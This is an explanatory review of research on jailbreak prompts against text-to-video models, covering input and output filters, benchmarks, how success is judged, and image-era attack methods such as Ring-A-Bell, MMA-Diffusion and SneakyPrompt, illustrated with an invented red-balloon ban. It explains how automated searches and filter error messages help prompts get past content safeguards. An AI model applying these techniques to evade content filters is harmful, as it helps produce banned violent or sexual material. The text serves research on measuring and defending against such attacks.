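# Optimized and transferred jailbreak prompts against text-to-video models

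## What is a jailbreak prompt against a video generator, and what stands in its way?

A text-to-video model turns a written description, the prompt, into a short video clip. Companies that offer these models to the public forbid some kinds of content, such as graphic violence and sexual videos, and use separate software meant to block it. A jailbreak prompt is written to make the system produce the forbidden content anyway. An attacker can write one by hand, but much of the research automates the work. A program proposes many prompts, scores them and keeps the better ones, or researchers take prompts that worked against an image generator and try them on a video model.

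Suppose a provider bans red balloons. An attacker's original request is a plainly worded one for a red balloon over a park. Submitted unchanged, it is a direct prompt, the baseline for any attack. A jailbreak prompt is some other wording that the system accepts and that still produces a clip with a red balloon in it. If the wording is so indirect that the clip shows a kite instead, the attack has failed even though the prompt got past the filter.

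### From prompt to clip

A hosted system is a model that a provider offers through an app or a programming interface (API), together with the provider's filters. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Two Frames Matter*, write it as a chain of three functions:

Y = f_post( g( f_pre(X) ) )

Here X is the prompt, f_pre the input filter, g the generator, f_post the output filter and Y the clip that reaches the user. They then express an attack's chance of success as the chance of passing the first filter times the chance of passing the second. But their own test of success also demands an unsafe clip, so the product needs a middle term:

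P(success) = P(prompt passes) × P(clip shows the content, given that the prompt passed) × P(clip passes, given that it shows the content)

In an invented example where a prompt passes the input filter with probability 0.8 and the other two steps succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, the attack works one time in ten. Evading the input filter every time would raise that only to one in eight.

The input filter may be a list of banned words, a classifier that assigns the prompt a risk score, or both. A word list that contains "balloon" blocks only that word. A classifier can catch paraphrases, but the provider has to choose the score at which it blocks a prompt, and a strict threshold also blocks harmless requests, such as those from people planning a birthday party.

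Some systems then rewrite the prompt. Google's Veo has used a language model to add scene description, camera motion and sound effects, because detailed prompts give better videos. Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* describes the feature as on by default for Veo 2. The API returned the rewritten text only when the original had fewer than 30 words, so an attacker who used a longer prompt could not see what the generator had received. Rewriting ought to hurt attacks that depend on an exact string of characters more than attacks that work through meaning, though it could also spell out what the attacker had left vague.

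Next, the text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, lists of numbers that steer generation. The choice of encoder varies among video models and affects whether attacks carry over from image models.

Video generators usually work by diffusion. A neural network is trained to remove random noise from compressed versions of real videos. To make a new clip, the system starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, guided by the encoder's vectors, until a coherent compressed video remains. Google's technical report on Veo describes this procedure, with a transformer (the type of network behind language models) doing the denoising. The compressed video covers the whole clip, so the frames form together and influence one another. A decoder then expands the result into pixels. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt can produce an acceptable clip on one run and a forbidden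 one on another. Veo's API accepts a seed, a number that fixes the randomness, and could return up to four clips per request for Veo 2.

The generator itself can be an obstacle, because it may be unable to draw what the attacker wants. Google states in the same report that it removed unsafe captions from Veo's training data and filtered the training videos for safety. A model that has seen few red balloons may draw them badly. A model can also fail because it draws poorly in general. *T2VSafetyBench*, a 2024 study of nine video models by Miao, Zhu and colleagues, found that Open-Sora-Plan often drew public figures nobody could recognize, so its low rate of unsafe videos in that category reflected poor drawing rather than a safeguard. The commercial model Pika seldom refused requests for branded goods, but its videos mostly came out without the logos, which the researchers attributed to its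 training.

The output filter comes last and examines the finished clip. Clever wording helps here only if it also changes what appears on screen. Miao and colleagues' results for pornographic prompts suggest how much this stage can matter. Human reviewers judged none of the videos from Gen-3 and Stable Video Diffusion unsafe, and both systems checked the video after generation. They judged 29.4% unsafe for Pika, which checked only the text, and 44.7% for Open-Sora, which checked neither. The comparison is not controlled, because the generators differ as well as the filters. Open-Sora-Plan also had no detector, but its figure was 19.7%.

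Open models, whose weights anyone can download, lack most of this chain. Chen and colleagues list Wan, CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo as having neither an input nor an output filter, though whoever runs the model may add one. Without filters, only the middle term of the product remains, and a "successful jailbreak" means that the model generated what the prompt asked for, directly or indirectly. That is useful to know about a model, but getting the same clip out of a hosted system also requires passing its filters, so a success rate averaged over both kinds of target mixes two different results.

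### What the providers state

OpenAI has published the most detail about its safeguards. According to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), classifiers checked the prompt and any uploaded image before generation. Afterwards, a second stage checked video frames, audio transcripts and text descriptions of the scene, using classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a "reasoning monitor", a model trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies. Sora 2 launched without text-to-video generation of public figures, and it blocked other real people unless they had opted in. *Launching Sora responsibly* adds that OpenAI set stricter policies than for images because of Sora's realism and the addition of motion and sound.

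The system card also reports how often the output stage blocked unsafe videos, which OpenAI generated by running thousands of its testers' adversarial prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the model. The share blocked ranged from 95.10% for violence and gore to 99.70% for self-harm. OpenAI also measured how often harmless material got through, and self-harm had the lowest rate there, at 94.60%, despite having the highest block rate for unsafe videos.

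About one in twenty violent videos therefore got past the output stage. A whole attack could succeed less often, since these figures leave out the input filter. It could also succeed more often, because OpenAI's testers gathered their prompts beforehand, while an automated search adjusts its prompts to what the filter lets through.

Google Cloud's public documentation for Veo, *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, explains how developers can recognize a block. An error message about the prompt means the input filter blocked it, while fewer videos than requested means the output filter withheld some. Support codes correspond to categories of harm. Honest developers need this information to fix their requests, but attackers can also use it to learn whether the prompt or the generated video triggered a filter, which narrows down what to change.

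The evidence on Kling's filters comes from outside testers and is conflicting. Miao and colleagues found in 2024 that the model, made by the Chinese company Kuaishou, had a text detector that refused prompts with politically sensitive keywords. A year later, in *VEIL*, Ying, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the APIs of four commercial systems with prompts from the 2024 benchmark and inferred the filters from the replies. They concluded that Pixverse and Seedance checked both prompt and video, while Hailuo and Kling 2.1 Master checked only the video. Kuaishou may have changed the system between the two tests. Ying, Chen and colleagues may also have missed a filter limited to political terms, since they used 50 or 100 random prompts (the paper gives both numbers) on many subjects. *Two Frames Matter* lists the same result for Kling, but it shares several authors with *VEIL*, so it does not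 independently confirm the finding.

### Which versions still exist

OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the Sora app and website closed on 26 April 2026 and gives 24 September 2026 as the end date for the API. The app had lasted less than seven months. A notice on the original launch page, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), confirms that the product is no longer available. The Information's October 2026 newsletter *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company intends to bring it back.

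Google has also been replacing older versions of Veo. Its Gemini API release notes announced that Veo 2 and Veo 3 would shut down on 30 June 2026 and pointed developers to Veo 3.1. Google Cloud dates Veo 3's release to 29 July 2025, eleven months before the shutdown date. Google has since built a second line of video models, Gemini Omni. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) introduced the latest of these on 5 November, a model that makes clips of up to 15 seconds. In November, the menu on Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page still listed Veo as well.

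So nobody outside these companies can now repeat an experiment on Sora 2 or Veo 3 under its original conditions, and the Sora 2 card describes the safeguards of a closed service. One set of Kling results comes from the 2024 release and the other from Kling 2.1 Master in late 2025. The name "Sora" also needs care in the older literature, because Miao and colleagues could not get access to the original Sora in 2024 and tested two open projects, Open-Sora and Open-Sora-Plan, instead.

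Experiments on open models stay repeatable for longer, because anyone who keeps the weights can rerun them, provided the paper identifies the model properly. Ying and colleagues properly identify Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B and CogVideoX-5B. However, they label their HunyuanVideo target "Hunyuan-1.8B-Instruct", the name of a language model from the same company, Tencent, so it is unclear which version they tested.

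### What the attacker can see, and three kinds of attack

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker can see of the target, the model or system under attack. With black-box access, the attacker submits prompts and observes the output. Chen and colleagues define a strict form in which the attacker knows nothing about the model's weights, training data or filter design, cannot alter any component, and can send only a limited number of prompts. Ying and colleagues assume much the same access, that of an ordinary customer who sees videos and error messages.

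White-box access means the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the result. Open models allow this, but hosted systems do not. An intermediate approach is to download a text encoder, optimize a prompt on it with full access, and then send that prompt to a system whose internals are hidden.

Three procedures are called "applying an image jailbreak to video" or something similar, but they test different things. The earlier red balloon example can illustrate the differences, with an image generator and a video generator that both ban red balloons.

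In the simplest case, the attacker finds a prompt that makes the image generator produce a balloon, then submits this transferred prompt unchanged to the video generator. Testing it can take a single target query (one submission to the target), and the result applies to that particular text.

The attacker may instead rerun the method that produced the prompt, this time on the video generator. A method that learns from its target's responses will then use the video generator's responses to produce new prompts. If the rerun fails, that is evidence against the method. How much a rerun differs from transfer depends on the method. Ring-A-Bell, an attack from the image literature that Ying and colleagues adapted as a baseline, builds its prompts from a text encoder without using the target's responses. Rerunning it on a video generator is close to plain transfer unless the attacker also switches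 to the video model's own encoder.

Finally, the attacker can run a search designed for video from the start. Such a search might score candidate prompts by the content of the whole clip, for instance by whether the balloon stays in view to the end, which a still image cannot show. Ying and colleagues' own attack is a search of this kind. A language model proposes prompts, and software captions the resulting videos and rates their harmfulness to decide which prompt to develop further. These searches can require several generations for each original request, so their success rates mean little without the number of queries.

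### T2VSafetyBench, the common stock of test prompts

Whichever procedure researchers choose, they need a set of unsafe requests to start from, and nearly all of them take it from T2VSafetyBench, the benchmark that Miao and colleagues built for their 2024 study. They drew up its categories from the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and from a survey of dozens of people who work on AI safety. There are 14, in four groups:

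- **Content:** pornography, borderline pornography, violence, gore and disturbing content.
- **Legal and rights-related:** public figures, discrimination, political sensitivity, and copyright and trademark infringement.
- **Societal:** illegal activities, and misinformation and falsehoods.
- **Temporal:** sequential actions, dynamic variation (one thing turning into another) and coherent context, such as subtitles that become offensive only when read in order.

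The temporal group exists only for video. The sequence looks harmful even though each frame looks harmless, so an output filter that judges frames one at a time could pass the entire clip.

The researchers defined these categories themselves, and a provider's rules may differ. The copyright category, for example, counts any video with a recognizable brand logo as unsafe. A hosted system with no rule against logos will produce one on request, and the benchmark will record an unsafe video even though the prompt evaded no safeguard. An average over all 14 categories therefore combines content that providers work hard to block with content that some may not try to block.

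The full set holds 5,151 prompts from several origins.

| Origin | Prompts |
|---|---|
| VidProM, a collection of prompts that real users typed into video generators | 1,787 |
| UnsafeBench, a set of images for which the team wrote matching prompts | 665 |
| Gate2AI, a website where users share prompts | 302 |
| I2P, a set of prompts for testing image generators | 87 |
| The language model GPT-4, with human screening | 1,558 |
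| Jailbreak methods from the image literature | 752 |

The team started with VidProM's 1.67 million prompts, kept those that an automatic toxicity detector gave a probability above 0.8, and then selected from these by hand. Only about a third of the benchmark consists of prompts that people are known to have given a video generator.

The 752 prompts in the last row, about 15% of the set, come from Ring-A-Bell, JPA and BSPA, three attacks on image generators. A direct baseline that uses T2VSafetyBench's prompts unchanged therefore includes some that are already attacks, and running a new attack on those prompts alters them a second time. They also aren't clean examples of transferred prompts, because the T2VSafetyBench team screened and adjusted its attack prompts by hand.

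Miao and colleagues ran their own tests on a subset of 689 prompts, with one video per prompt and model, because of the computing required and because some systems blocked them. The subset's categories differ in size. The published percentages are consistent with about 85 prompts for pornography and 21 for copyright, so one video changes a model's copyright score by nearly five points.

To deal with the mixture, Ying and colleagues kept only unique prompts in natural language and drew 50 at random from each category, 700 in all. Chen and colleagues later did the same. In these sets, each video counts for two percentage points within its category, and the direct baseline is much closer to a test of unaltered prompts. The language filter would remove the garbled strings that some earlier attacks on image generators produce, but an altered prompt that reads like ordinary English could still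 get through.

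## When does a generated video count as a successful jailbreak?

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of original requests, or sometimes of prompts, for which they count the attack as successful. The rate depends on what they count as a success. In the red balloon example, a prompt that gets past the input filter may produce a kite, a red balloon in the wrong place, or a balloon that vanishes after a few frames. Papers on video jailbreaks differ in whether they count such clips as successes and in how they decide what a clip shows.

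### Four conditions and two definitions

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TempQ-Jail*, separate four conditions and mark each as 1 (met) or 0 (not met):

- G: the prompt passes the input filter.
- R: the video shows unsafe content of the targeted kind.
- I: the video keeps the intent of the original request.
- P: the unsafe event persists over time.

They then define two indicators of success:

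y_ASR = G × R × I

y_TP = G × R × I × P

Basic success (y_ASR) requires the first three conditions and strict success (y_TP) requires all four, because each is a product that becomes zero if any factor is zero. For example, a provider might ban red balloons, and the original request might be for a red balloon drifting over a park.

| What happens | G | R | I | P | y_ASR | y_TP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
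| The filter blocks the prompt | 0 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| The clip shows a kite over the park | 1 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| The clip shows a red balloon tied to a shop counter | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| A red balloon crosses the park but vanishes after a few frames | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A red balloon drifts over the park to the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

G covers only the input filter because the system that Fang and colleagues attacked had no output filter. They ran the open model CogVideoX-5B on their own machines, behind a text filter they built from the language model GPT-4o mini. On a hosted system with an output filter, the clip would also have to pass that filter.

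Whether unsafe content must persist through a video for the jailbreak to count as successful depends on whether we use the provider's standard or the attacker's. If a provider bans red balloons, a video that shows one for half a second already breaks the rule, but an attacker who wants usable footage needs the balloon to stay on screen. In *T2V-OptJail*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) take the attacker's view and argue that a few unsafe frames have little impact because they pass quickly during playback.

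P is also the hardest of the four to reproduce. Fang and colleagues give no minimum duration or share of frames for it, and they name no judging model. In their ethics statement, they mention only that they viewed the videos to score outcomes. The clips had 17 frames at about 8 frames per second, so "persistent" means persistent within roughly two seconds.

Still, adding P changed the results. Fang and colleagues tested seven attacks on 70 requests, with up to ten target queries for each. T2V-OptJail, the prompt search by Liu and colleagues, reached basic success on 77.1% of requests, ahead of DACA, an attack from the image literature, at 72.9%. The order reversed for strict success, with DACA at 61.4% and T2V-OptJail at 57.1%. Each lead is only three requests, so neither ranking is secure. The drop within each method is clearer, as 14 of T2V-OptJail's 54 basic successes failed the persistence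 test, compared with 8 of DACA's 51.

### Where attempts fail

Fang and colleagues also sorted every query into one of five outcomes, which match the rows of the balloon table. For most methods, the most common failure was a prompt that passed the filter but produced a safe video (the kite row). This happened on 72.7% of queries for DACA, 83.7% for SceneSplit, 84.0% for TFM and 88.5% for the attack in *SPARK*. SceneSplit, which divides a request into several scenes, comes from *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* by Lee, Park and colleagues (2025). TFM is the attack in *Two Frames Matter*. *SPARK*, by Ying, Chen and colleagues (2025), is the retitled version of *VEIL*.

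The filter never blocked TFM's queries, yet only 2.2% of them ended in strict success. It blocked 12.7% of queries from TempQ-Jail, the team's own method for choosing which prompts to send first, but 11.0% of all TempQ-Jail queries succeeded. A low block rate is therefore weak evidence that an attack works. Prompts mild enough to pass the filter every time may also be too mild to produce the intended video.

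These proportions come from one test system. Its filter checked for direct and explicit descriptions of unsafe content, and a stricter filter would move failures from the second row of the table to the first. The two-second clips may also put an attack such as TFM at a disadvantage, because it depends on what the model generates between a clip's first and last frames. Chen and colleagues tested TFM on five-second clips.

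TFM's 2.2% is a share of queries. As a share of requests, its strict success rate was 20.0% (14 of 70). The rates differ because testing stopped at the first success for a request, while every failed request used all ten queries, so hard requests supply most of the queries. The published averages imply about 620 queries for TFM, and 14 successes in 620 queries is about 2.2%. The same calculation links TempQ-Jail's 11.0% of queries to its 65.4% of requests. A comparison of one paper's rate per query with another's rate per request could be off by a factor of six to nine.

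### From frames to a verdict

Most other papers use a language model that can read images to judge the video as a whole, following the procedure in T2VSafetyBench. In that paper, Miao and colleagues sampled one frame per second and gave GPT-4o the frames, the original prompt and a definition of the unsafe category. GPT-4o scored how fully the frames met the definition, from 0 to 100. A score of 60 means that the frames partly meet the definition but may be ambiguous, and 40 means that they are mostly safe but open to an unsafe reading. Miao and colleagues counted a video as unsafe if it scored above 50.

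The threshold therefore accepts clips that only partly fit the definition. Because the definition describes a category, the red balloon on the shop counter would count even though the attacker asked for one over a park. This procedure tests G and R but not I or P. The judge receives the original prompt with an instruction to go by the frames alone, but the prompt could still influence how it interprets an ambiguous frame.

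Later teams changed parts of the procedure. Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Safe Boundaries*, kept the frame rate and prompt format but replaced the judge with GPT-5. The main variants are these:

| Source | Frames | Judge | When a clip counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | One per second | GPT-4o | Score above 50 |
| Lee and colleagues | Sampled sequence | GPT-4o | Score of 60 or more |
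| Ying and colleagues | One per second | GPT-4 | One verdict on the whole clip |
| Chen and colleagues | One every half second | GPT-4o | Any single frame is unsafe |
| Peng and colleagues | One per second | GPT-5 | One verdict on the whole clip |

The two score thresholds are nearly equivalent because the scale describes levels only at steps of 20. How often frames are sampled matters more. If a balloon is visible for 0.4 seconds at a random point in the video, sampling one frame every second catches it 40% of the time, and sampling one every half second catches it 80%.

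Counting a clip as unsafe because of any one frame also makes false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless frames and its errors are independent, a harmless five-second clip sampled every half second (about ten frames) has a 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%, chance of at least one false alarm. The real figure would be lower because frames from one clip look alike, so errors would cluster. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may miss brief content between samples and may be too harsh on borderline clips.

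Their rule, which requires an unsafe frame, is also poorly suited to the benchmark's temporal categories. In the sequential action category, each frame is supposed to look harmless, so a judge following the rule could never count such a clip as a success. Yet Chen and colleagues report success rates of 54% to 70% for TFM in this category on the four commercial systems. Either single frames were already unsafe, and the clips did not show the risk that the category describes, or the judge considered more than single frames.

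*SPARK* and *Two Frames Matter* state different judging rules, but for pornography they report identical figures for the direct prompts, Ring-A-Bell and DACA on all four systems, twelve numbers in total. Fresh runs of a random generator on 50 prompts would be unlikely to match so exactly, so *Two Frames Matter* most likely reused *SPARK*'s measurements. If it did, and if both papers describe their rules correctly, Chen and colleagues judged TFM more leniently than its rivals. TFM's average lead over *VEIL* was 12 points on Hailuo, 3 on Kling and 1 on Seedance, and a difference in judging could easily produce the two smaller gaps.

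The change to GPT-5 is harder to assess. Peng and colleagues reran SceneSplit and obtained 56.0% on Kling v1 and 52.3% on Sora 2, compared with the 78.6% and 68.6% that Lee and colleagues reported. Some of the difference comes from the choice of categories, because Lee and colleagues left out public figures, copyright and coherent context, where the rerun did poorly. Over the 11 categories that both teams used, the rerun averaged 65.6% and 61.1%, which is still 13 and 7.5 points lower. A stricter judge could explain these gaps, but so could different prompts, changes to the hosted systems or a less faithful rerun of the attack. Having both judges score the same clips would show how much of the gap comes from the judge.

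### Do automated judges agree with people?

GPT-4o and human reviewers agree fairly well on average. Liu and colleagues had both judge the videos that T2V-OptJail produced from 700 prompts on each of four models. They also had both judge videos generated from the benchmark's unchanged prompts, so readers can check whether the attack's lead over this baseline depends on the judge.

| Target | Success rate, GPT-4o | Success rate, people | Lead over baseline, GPT-4o | Lead over baseline, people |
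|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pika | 55.9% | 57.6% | 8.2 points | 7.0 points |
| Luma | 43.0% | 46.7% | 10.1 points | 8.8 points |
| Kling | 37.9% | 36.1% | 8.6 points | 9.4 points |
| Open-Sora | 67.1% | 68.7% | 11.4 points | 10.0 points |

The two kinds of judge differ most on Luma, by 3.7 points. The attack still beats the baseline on every model when humans judge the videos, which is stronger evidence that the attack works than either success rate alone.

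Averages can hide disagreement between GPT-4o and human judges, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. On Luma, GPT-4o counted 36% of the dynamic variation clips as successes, while people counted 46%. On Open-Sora, GPT-4o counted 64% of the coherent context clips and people counted 54%. Each category has 50 prompts, so each gap is five clips. Equal rates also don't prove that the judges picked the same clips, since two judges could each flag a different half of the set.

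Miao and colleagues use correlation coefficients to address that last problem. At least three volunteers watched each video in full, and the researchers compared their assessments with GPT-4o's. The coefficients averaged 0.775 across the 14 categories, ranging from 0.627 for coherent context to 0.896 for public figures. They appear to be calculated from individual videos, because the nine models' overall rates for coherent context, as judged by the volunteers and by GPT-4o, correlate much more strongly, at about 0.9.

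The same data show that GPT-4o errs in a consistent direction within some categories. On all nine models, people rated more gore videos unsafe than GPT-4o did, and fewer coherent-context videos. On Pika, GPT-4o rated 43.1% of the coherent-context videos unsafe, while people rated 18.1% unsafe. The overall averages agree well partly because these errors cancel out. A paper that used this judge would therefore tend to understate an attack's success if it tested only gore and overstate it if it tested only coherent context.

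Miao and colleagues consider one frame per second sufficient because the models they tested changed the picture slowly, and they cite the high correlation as support. Their argument is reasonable for their 2024 videos but weaker for models that generate faster action. Even in their tests, the correlation was lowest in two temporal categories, coherent context and dynamic variation.

### When one score both guides the search and grades it

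An automated attack uses a judge's score to select which prompts to keep. If researchers use the same score to report success, their results will include prompts that were selected because the judge made a mistake, along with real successes.

In SceneSplit, Lee and colleagues have GPT-4o score each video during the attack. The search stops when a score reaches 60, and they use the same threshold to decide whether the request counts as a success. Each request gets up to 15 attempts.

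Suppose an attack on the balloon filter only ever produces kites, and the judge misclassifies 5% of kites as balloons. With one clip per request, the reported success rate is 5%. With 15 clips per request and independent errors, it is 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%. This is an extreme case, because errors on similar clips would tend to repeat. But SceneSplit also uses low scores as feedback when it rewrites a prompt, which can also steer it toward clips that the judge misclassifies.

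Lee and colleagues defend the judge by citing its high correlation with human judgments. But T2VSafetyBench measured that correlation on one video per prompt. The clips that end a SceneSplit search are selected because the judge scored them highly, so they will contain more false alarms than an ordinary sample.

The reported figures give a rough limit on how much selecting among attempts could have inflated the success rate. On Veo 2, a single attempt per request succeeded 42.7% of the time, and the full search reached 78.2%. The first number involves no selection, so any such inflation lies in the 35.5-point difference. Much of that gain is probably real, since repeated attempts on a random generator do find more unsafe videos. To separate the real gain from the inflation, researchers could have people or a different model rescore the final clips, or generate new clips from the final prompts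 and judge those.

Other attacks make the search score more independent of the final verdict. Ying and colleagues guide their search with written captions of the videos, which a language model rates for harm, and then have GPT-4 grade the frames. Peng and colleagues also search with captions and harm ratings before GPT-5 gives the final verdict. A judge that looks at the frames will often avoid a captioning mistake. Errors that both models make, such as reading a dark, tense scene as violent, would still affect the verdict.

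T2V-OptJail guides its search by whether the filter blocks a prompt and by several measures of similarity to the original request, but not by the final safety verdict. If the search had been exploiting GPT-4o's mistakes, GPT-4o should have counted clearly more successes than people did, but it counted fewer on three of the four models. This is reassuring about T2V-OptJail, but we can't assume the same of SceneSplit, whose search does use the judge.

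### What similarity scores can show

Most success rates leave out condition I, so some papers add a similarity score to show that the videos still match the original request. A captioning model describes the video, and the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with descriptions, turns the caption and the prompt into vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between these vectors, which is 1 for identical texts.

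On Pika, Liu and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.257 for the benchmark's unchanged prompts and 0.266 for T2V-OptJail, and they conclude that their attack preserves meaning better. But when a filter blocked a prompt or its video, they substituted an all-black video and scored that. The average therefore mixes two quantities:

average similarity = r × s_video + (1 − r) × s_black

Here r is the share of prompts that return a video, s_video is the average similarity for those videos, and s_black is the score for a black one. In an invented example, real videos score 0.27 and black ones 0.22 under both methods. If the unchanged prompts return a video 74% of the time, the average over all prompts is 0.257. If the attack raises that share to 92%, the average is 0.266. This difference equals the full published gap, even though no video has become more faithful.

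The actual values of s_video and s_black may differ from these, so the example doesn't prove that blocking caused the gap, but it does mean the gap can't show that meaning was better preserved. The other results don't settle the question either, because on all four models the method with the higher success rate also has the higher similarity, which we would expect under either explanation. Averaging similarity over only the returned videos would be more informative, though it would still favour T2V-OptJail somewhat, since its search directly maximizes the similarity between caption and request.

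The absolute values can hardly be compared across papers. Lee and colleagues also use CLIP's text encoder to compare captions with requests, but SceneSplit averages 0.53, about twice the figures for T2V-OptJail. They used a newer captioning model, different target systems and fewer categories. They also measured the videos generated during the attack and don't mention substituting black videos. Any of these differences could raise the score. The variance of 0.0219 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.15, which is wide on this scale, though they call the variance exceptionally low.

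Comparisons within one paper are more useful, and one by Lee and colleagues shows why condition I matters. When they had SceneSplit paraphrase more aggressively on Veo 2, its success rate rose from 78.2% to 80.9%, while average similarity fell from 0.531 to 0.505. They interpret this as a trade-off in which the videos drift from the original request. The rise is only six requests out of 220 and could be chance. But the success rule would not have penalized the drift, because it counts any unsafe clip as a success, even if it isn't what the attacker asked for.

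## What do jailbreak methods built for image generators optimize?

Researchers began automating jailbreaks against image generators in 2023, and Fang and colleagues describe that work as the direct predecessor of today's video attacks. An automated attack needs a way to tell which of two prompts is better. Image attacks compare vectors from the text encoder, use the target model's responses, or have a language model restate the request. This choice determines how many images an attack must generate and what its success on another model depends on.

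Teams also attacked different safeguards. Some targeted filters, while others targeted concept removal, in which developers retrain an image generator, or steer it during generation, so that it stops producing a particular thing. For example, a generator with balloons removed would accept a request for a balloon but draw an empty sky.

### Matching vectors in the text encoder

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, mainly tested concept removal. They suspected that removal breaks the link between a concept and its usual words but leaves other wordings that still lead to it. To find such wordings, they first collect N pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the concept is present. With f as the text encoder, the average difference between the paired vectors represents the concept:

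ĉ = (1/N) Σ [ f(sentence with the concept) − f(sentence without it) ]

They then take a starting prompt P and look for a new prompt P̂, with a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words), that minimizes

‖ f(P̂) − f(P) − η·ĉ ‖²

The new prompt's vector should therefore be close to f(P) + η·ĉ, the starting prompt's vector with the concept added, where η sets the concept's strength.

Suppose the concept is a balloon and the encoder turns each text into two numbers (real encoders use hundreds). In one pair of sentences, adding a balloon moves the vector from (1, 1) to (1, 4), a change of (0, 3). In another, it moves the vector from (0, 2) to (1, 3), a change of (1, 1). The average change ĉ is (0.5, 2). If the starting prompt describes an empty park and has the vector (3, 1), then with η = 2 the search target is (3, 1) + (1, 4) = (4, 5). The squared distance from the starting prompt to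 this target is 1² + 4² = 17.

Suppose each prompt has two tokens and the encoder adds their vectors, where the possible tokens are A = (2, 1), B = (1, 1), C = (1, 0) and D = (2, 3).

| Prompt | Vector | Squared distance from (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A B | (3, 2) | 10 |
| C D | (3, 3) | 5 |
| A D | (4, 4) | 1 |
| C B | (2, 1) | 20 |

Hsu and colleagues search with a genetic algorithm that starts from random prompts, here AB and CD. It crosses them by joining the beginning of one to the end of the other, which gives AD and CB. It keeps AD for the next round because AD has the smallest distance, and it discards CB. It also occasionally replaces a token at random, which introduces tokens that none of the starting prompts contained.

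The real runs began with 200 random prompts and lasted 3,000 generations. If the population stayed at 200, each finished prompt took about 600,000 encoder calculations, without producing any images. The attacker needs access only to the encoder, here the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP.

On a model altered with ESD, which removes concepts through fine-tuning, the finished prompts raised the share of images with nudity from 13% to 36%. On SLD-Max, which steers generation away from unsafe concepts, the share rose from 2% to 42%. Adding an image filter after generation cut these shares to 9% and 7%, respectively.

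The distance imperfectly predicts what a generator will produce. When Hsu and colleagues also tried a gradient-based search for the same objective, success fell from 36% to 12% on ESD but rose from 35% to 57% on a model that used negative prompts (lists of things to avoid). If distance alone determined success, the same search should have done better on both models.

The objective also does nothing to keep banned words out of the prompt. Hsu and colleagues report that Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and Gen-2 would have blocked nearly all the raw prompts for nudity, so the team edited the prompts by hand. The edits averaged between 33.5 and 44.5 token changes per prompt, depending on the service. A raw prompt has only 16 tokens, so the edits must have added text. The successes on hosted services are partly due to this editing. The team also submitted some prompts to the video version of Gen-2 and published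 screenshots of the clips.

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *MMA-Diffusion*, build the word restriction into the search. They start from the original request and maximize

cos( f(P̂), f(original request) ), where P̂ contains no word from a banned list

In the balloon example, the new prompt should have nearly the same vector as a request for a red balloon over a park, without the word "balloon". The search begins with random tokens. The program uses gradients from the encoder to estimate how much each vocabulary token would raise the cosine similarity at each position. It then samples combinations of the most promising tokens, keeps the best prompt and repeats. This requires full access to an encoder, and the team used the one in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model.

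The search uses no image queries. For the hosted services Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai, the team prepared ten prompts for each of 30 requests and counted a request as successful if any of the ten worked. By that measure, 83% of requests succeeded on Midjourney and 90% on Leonardo.Ai. The published breakdown gives per-prompt success rates of about 32% and 72%, respectively. For adult content on Midjourney, the per-prompt rate was only 4%, because the service blocked 78% of those prompts and most of the rest produced nothing explicit.

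The method was weak on requests for public figures. Their names were on the banned list, and the images often showed someone associated with the person instead.

### Learning from the target's responses

An attacker who can see the target's responses can adjust a prompt to the safeguard in use. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *SneakyPrompt*, do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a reward for each. The program first identifies the words most likely to trigger the filter. A small neural network then proposes replacements assembled from fragments of words, and each query to the target earns the reward

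r = similarity between the image and the original request, if an image comes back

r = −q / (10·Q), if the filter blocks the attempt

Here q is the number of the current query and Q is the maximum, set at 60. The penalty for a blocked query is 0.01 on the sixth query and 0.1 on the sixtieth. The attacker computes the similarity as a cosine, using their own copy of CLIP, and stops searching once it reaches 0.26. With the filter off, the original requests had an average similarity of 0.298.

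To avoid offensive material, part of the study used a filter that bans cats and dogs. The other filters covered sexual and violent images. All but the last were used with Stable Diffusion.

| Filter | Average queries | Bypass rate | Bypass rate when reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned words | 2.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | 9.5 | 100% | 69% |
| Image classifier | 17.2 | 100% | 72% |
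| Cat and dog image classifier | 17.3 | 99% | 59% |
| Text classifier | 19.7 | 79% | 100% |
| Image classifier built on CLIP | 22.3 | 100% | 70% |
| DALL·E 2's filter, design unknown | 24.5 | 57% | 100% |

Yang, Hui and colleagues define the bypass rate as a share of queries. But their figures must be shares of requests, because the rate per query can't be 100% if a success takes 9.5 queries on average.

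Guiding the choice of replacements with the reward reduced the average number of queries needed against Stable Diffusion's own filter from 1,094 to 9.5. Scoring candidates with the text encoder alone, before sending anything to the target, reduced the average further to 2.2, but the bypass rate fell to 96% and the images matched the request less closely.

The last column of the table shows how often a successful prompt worked again when the team resubmitted it. Text filters gave the same result every time. Filters that examine images blocked about 30% to 40% of the reused prompts, because new random noise produced a new image. DALL·E 2's 100% would fit a filter that checks only the prompt, but the team did not know how DALL·E 2's filter worked.

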